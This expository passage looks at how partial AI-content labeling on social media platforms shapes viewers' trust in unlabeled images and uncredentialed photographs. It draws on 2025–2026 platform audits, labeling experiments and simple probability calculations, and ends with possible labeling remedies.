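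Research on fact-checking first showed that missing warnings can mislead. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings slightly more. Readers may assume that fact-checkers have looked at everything and cleared whatever has no warning. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, convert the 2020 results to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.032 and raised belief in unmarked headlines by about 0.011. Both effects grew in a second experiment with larger warnings. But the rise for unmarked headlines disappeared when the researchers also put "verified" labels on some headlines, which let readers see that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

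Wittenberg and colleagues predicted a similar effect for AI labels, an "implied authenticity effect" in which labeling some AI pictures makes unlabeled pictures seem real.

### How much a missing AI label tells a viewer

Some of that extra confidence is justified. Suppose a share *b* of the pictures in a feed is AI-made, and the platform labels a share *c* of those and never labels a real photograph by mistake. Unlabeled AI pictures then make up *b*(1 − *c*) of the feed, and all unlabeled pictures make up 1 − *bc*. The chance that an unlabeled picture is AI-made is therefore

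*b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*).

If 30% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made and the platform labels 30% of those, an unlabeled picture still has a 23% chance of being AI-made. On a similar platform that labels 90% of its AI-made pictures, the chance is 4%. A missing label is weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-made on the first platform and strong evidence on the second, but the two feeds may look much the same to a viewer.

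Two audits in 2026 measured coverage by uploading AI-generated files and counting how many the platforms labeled:

| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The March figures come from Indicator, a publication on digital deception, which posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labeled only 169 of 516 posts. The September figures come from *Drowning in AI Slop*, for which Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten generators. Because that sample is small and the March and September audits used different tools, the table is only a rough guide to how much coverage improved.

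According to IPTC, Instagram seemed to read the metadata tag that Meta's generator writes but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. This explains some of the missing labels in March, since the same picture could get a label on one site and none on the other.

Upload tests probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive posts, because the testers left the provenance marks in the files. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts, collected at the end of August 2026 and uploaded at various times since August 2023. Of the posts they judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58% had a platform label or another visible disclosure, such as a watermark. But they found 43 deepfakes by searching for words like "war", "police" and "explosion", and only 14 had a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

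These counts can replace the assumed figures. About 28% of the 500 posts were AI-generated or 3D-rendered, as were about 14% of the posts with no disclosure. In searches for terms like "war" and "police", 11% of the posts were deepfakes, as were about 8% of the unlabeled ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it. Someone looking at unlabeled war footage should have been only slightly more confident that it was real than if the platform had no labels.

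### Whether labels make unlabeled pictures seem real

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the implied authenticity effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly political. Six had real news photographs, and six had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag. One group saw no labels, and the other two saw a label on three of the six AI pictures, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

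Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each label lowered the rating of the picture that carried it by about 0.09, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable. Both groups were told that the post contained AI-generated media, because the text under the "Misleading" label disclosed this too. The similar effects therefore may not mean that people read "AI-generated" as "misleading".

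In the groups that saw labels, ratings of unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth the size of the drop that labels caused. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures, and only the first was statistically significant. Much of the extra trust may therefore have gone to real photographs, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

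The average rise of 0.019 is also small compared with the rise that the missing labels could have justified. Participants in the label groups saw nine unlabeled posts, six of which were real. Someone who knew those numbers but couldn't judge the pictures by eye should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled picture was real from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know the numbers, and their ratings weren't exactly probabilities, but such a small rise doesn't suggest that they trusted missing labels blindly.

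If the two effects stay the same at other levels of coverage, labeling a third of AI pictures would lower average belief in AI pictures by 0.030 because of the labels and raise it by 0.013 because of the pictures the platform missed. By this rough estimate, labels would do more harm than good only if the platform labeled less than about 17% of AI pictures. The estimate leaves out false posts with human-made pictures.

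Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also found that labeling only some AI pictures made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels lowered people's belief in posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labeling some pictures had close to zero overall effect on how people judged unlabeled AI pictures. They attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Seeing labels on other pictures leads people to infer that an unlabeled one is authentic, but it also reminds them that AI pictures are around, which makes them more skeptical of everything. If they are right, labeling on a real platform could make people either more or less trusting of unlabeled pictures,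 depending on which effect is larger there. The labels also changed people's beliefs about how a picture was made but not about whether it was true, which is evidence against the view that people generally read AI labels as verdicts.

### False claims with real photographs

Pawelczyk and colleagues used real photographs only for events that had happened, so their experiment can't show how labels affect a post like the flood photograph, where the picture is real but the caption is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included posts of that kind in an April 2025 study, which asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 posts were true. The posts covered every combination of true or false claim and real or AI-generated picture.

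A control group saw no labels, and a labeling group saw "AI-generated" on every AI picture. In a mislabeling group, a third of the AI pictures had no label and a third of the human-made pictures were wrongly labeled "AI-generated".

The researchers measured how well each person told true claims from false ones with a score called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims that the person judged true (hits), and *F* is the share of false claims they judged true (false alarms). The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell true from false judges the same share of each to be true and scores 0. Becoming more willing to believe any claim raises both *H* and *F*, so it doesn't by itself improve the score.

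Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. People were slightly *worse* at the task when they had labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The share of true claims they believed fell from 43% to 41%, and the share of false claims they believed stayed at 28%. (The sensitivity figures are averages of individual scores, so they can't be recomputed from these shares.)

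The overall numbers hide changes in opposite directions. Compared with the control group, this is how often people in the two label groups judged each kind of claim correctly:

| | Human-made picture | AI-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | No significant change | Less often |
| **False claim** | Less often | More often (84.9%, up from 82.1%) |

AI labels helped people judge false claims that had AI pictures, with about 28 more people in every thousand giving the right answer. But false claims with human-made pictures, such as an old photograph with a new caption, became a little more convincing because other posts had AI labels.

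One explanation is the implied truth effect, in which people take a missing AI label as a sign that the claim is true. But then labels should also have raised belief in true claims with human-made pictures, and they didn't. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest instead that the labels distracted participants, who may have been so busy looking out for AI that they forgot a real photograph can mislead too. Researchers could test these explanations by telling some participants that the labels have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. That should remove an implied truth effect but not necessarily a distraction.

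The instructions may have encouraged the misreading. The researchers told participants to identify false claims, and told those in the label groups that the platform flagged AI images. Participants could naturally have assumed that the flags were meant to help with the task. People scrolling through a feed get no such hint, so they may rely on labels less.

The comparison between the labeling and mislabeling groups is harder to interpret. When a third of the AI pictures had no label, participants were more likely to believe the claims that went with AI pictures, whether true or false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took a missing label as a sign of truth. But the result would be the same if people concluded nothing from a missing label, because an unlabeled picture avoids the suspicion that a label causes. A better test would compare the unlabeled AI pictures in the mislabeling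 group with the same pictures in the control group. The wrong labels on human-made pictures made no significant difference.

Of the 897 participants asked about labeling errors, 426 thought that missing labels on AI pictures and wrong labels on real ones were equally bad, 301 were more worried about missing labels, and 156 were more worried about wrong ones. In the focus groups before the survey, one person worried that people would blindly accept any picture without an AI tag as real. Another said they would lose all trust in a labeling system after a single error, a standard that none of the platforms in the 2026 audits would meet.

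### Taking a missing credential as a sign of fakery

People who expect a real photograph to have a record from the camera can make the opposite error and conclude that a photograph without one is fake. Credentials are optional and easily lost, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a credential as evidence of provenance but draws no conclusion from a missing one.

Suppose again that 30% of pictures are AI-made, and that 5% of the genuine ones have a camera credential while none of the AI-made ones do. The chance that a picture is genuine is then 70% before a viewer looks for a credential, and still 69% after the viewer finds none.

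The 5% is an assumption. As an old and rough comparison, a 2018 study by the company Imatag found copyright metadata on 3% of images on the internet (cited in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, 2025). Using 3% instead hardly changes the answer.

Doubting a picture because it lacks a credential would become more reasonable if credentials became common. If half of all genuine pictures had visible camera credentials, a picture without one would have a 54% chance of being genuine. If 90% had them, the chance would fall to 19%. That doubt would then usually be right, but it would be unfair to people with older phones and to anyone whose picture had lost its credential in a screenshot.

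Many AI generators write C2PA records too. Of the 17 generated files that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, 11 had a record that a public checking tool could verify before upload. Suppose that 70% of pictures are genuine, and that 30% of AI pictures and 5% of genuine ones still have a record when they reach the viewer. A picture with no record would then have a 76% chance of being genuine, up from 70%, so viewers would be wrong to treat the missing record as a sign of fakery.

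A missing credential can mislead people only if they expect to see one. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, whose participants trusted a non-deceptive picture less when its record was marked "incomplete". Campaigns that teach people to look for credentials could similarly reduce trust in pictures that have none.

People who want to deny a real photograph can also exploit this error. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss unwelcome evidence as AI-made. A politician could try to discredit a real but embarrassing picture by correctly pointing out that it has no credential. Indicator lists real images dismissed as synthetic among the current problems with AI content, though it doesn't link them to missing credentials.

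### Making missing marks less misleading

The obvious remedy for missing AI labels is to label more AI content. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that people who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Instagram and Facebook must label them. In August, Instagram's disclosure rule still did not cover images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled posts that it detects and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

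Labeling more AI pictures makes it safer to trust an unlabeled one, but it also gives people more reason to do so. Suppose a platform labels 90% of AI pictures, and most of the rest come from people who removed the marks to deceive. Viewers who trust unlabeled pictures will usually be right, but they will be wrong about the pictures that do the most harm. Even labeling every AI picture wouldn't help with the flood photograph, which should never have an AI label.

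Another option is to label both kinds of content, as Pennycook and colleagues did when they added "verified" labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a label such as "Human-made" alongside the AI label. This might stop people from assuming that everything without an AI label is real. But "verified" meant that somebody had checked the headline, whereas "human-made" would describe only the picture. The flood photograph would qualify, and some viewers would probably take the label as support for the false caption. Real photographs that had lost their records would get neither label, which could make them look more suspicious than they do now.

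A platform could also show "origin unknown" on pictures it has no provenance information for. The notice would be accurate and would correct both errors, since it gives no reason to think the picture is real or fake, but none of the experiments described here tested it. It would have to appear on most pictures, so people might soon stop noticing it, or they might read it as an accusation, as Feng and colleagues' participants seem to have done with "incomplete". It would probably work better in a panel that people open to find out where a picture came from.

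That panel could also include the platform's own estimate of what share of AI content it labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose the weaknesses of their labeling systems, and a coverage figure would be a simple way to do that. Outsiders now have to run audits to get one. The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that users can't filter it for labeling decisions on the four platforms they studied. If a platform told viewers that it misses about two in three deepfakes of news events, few of them would take a missing label as proof that a war video was real.
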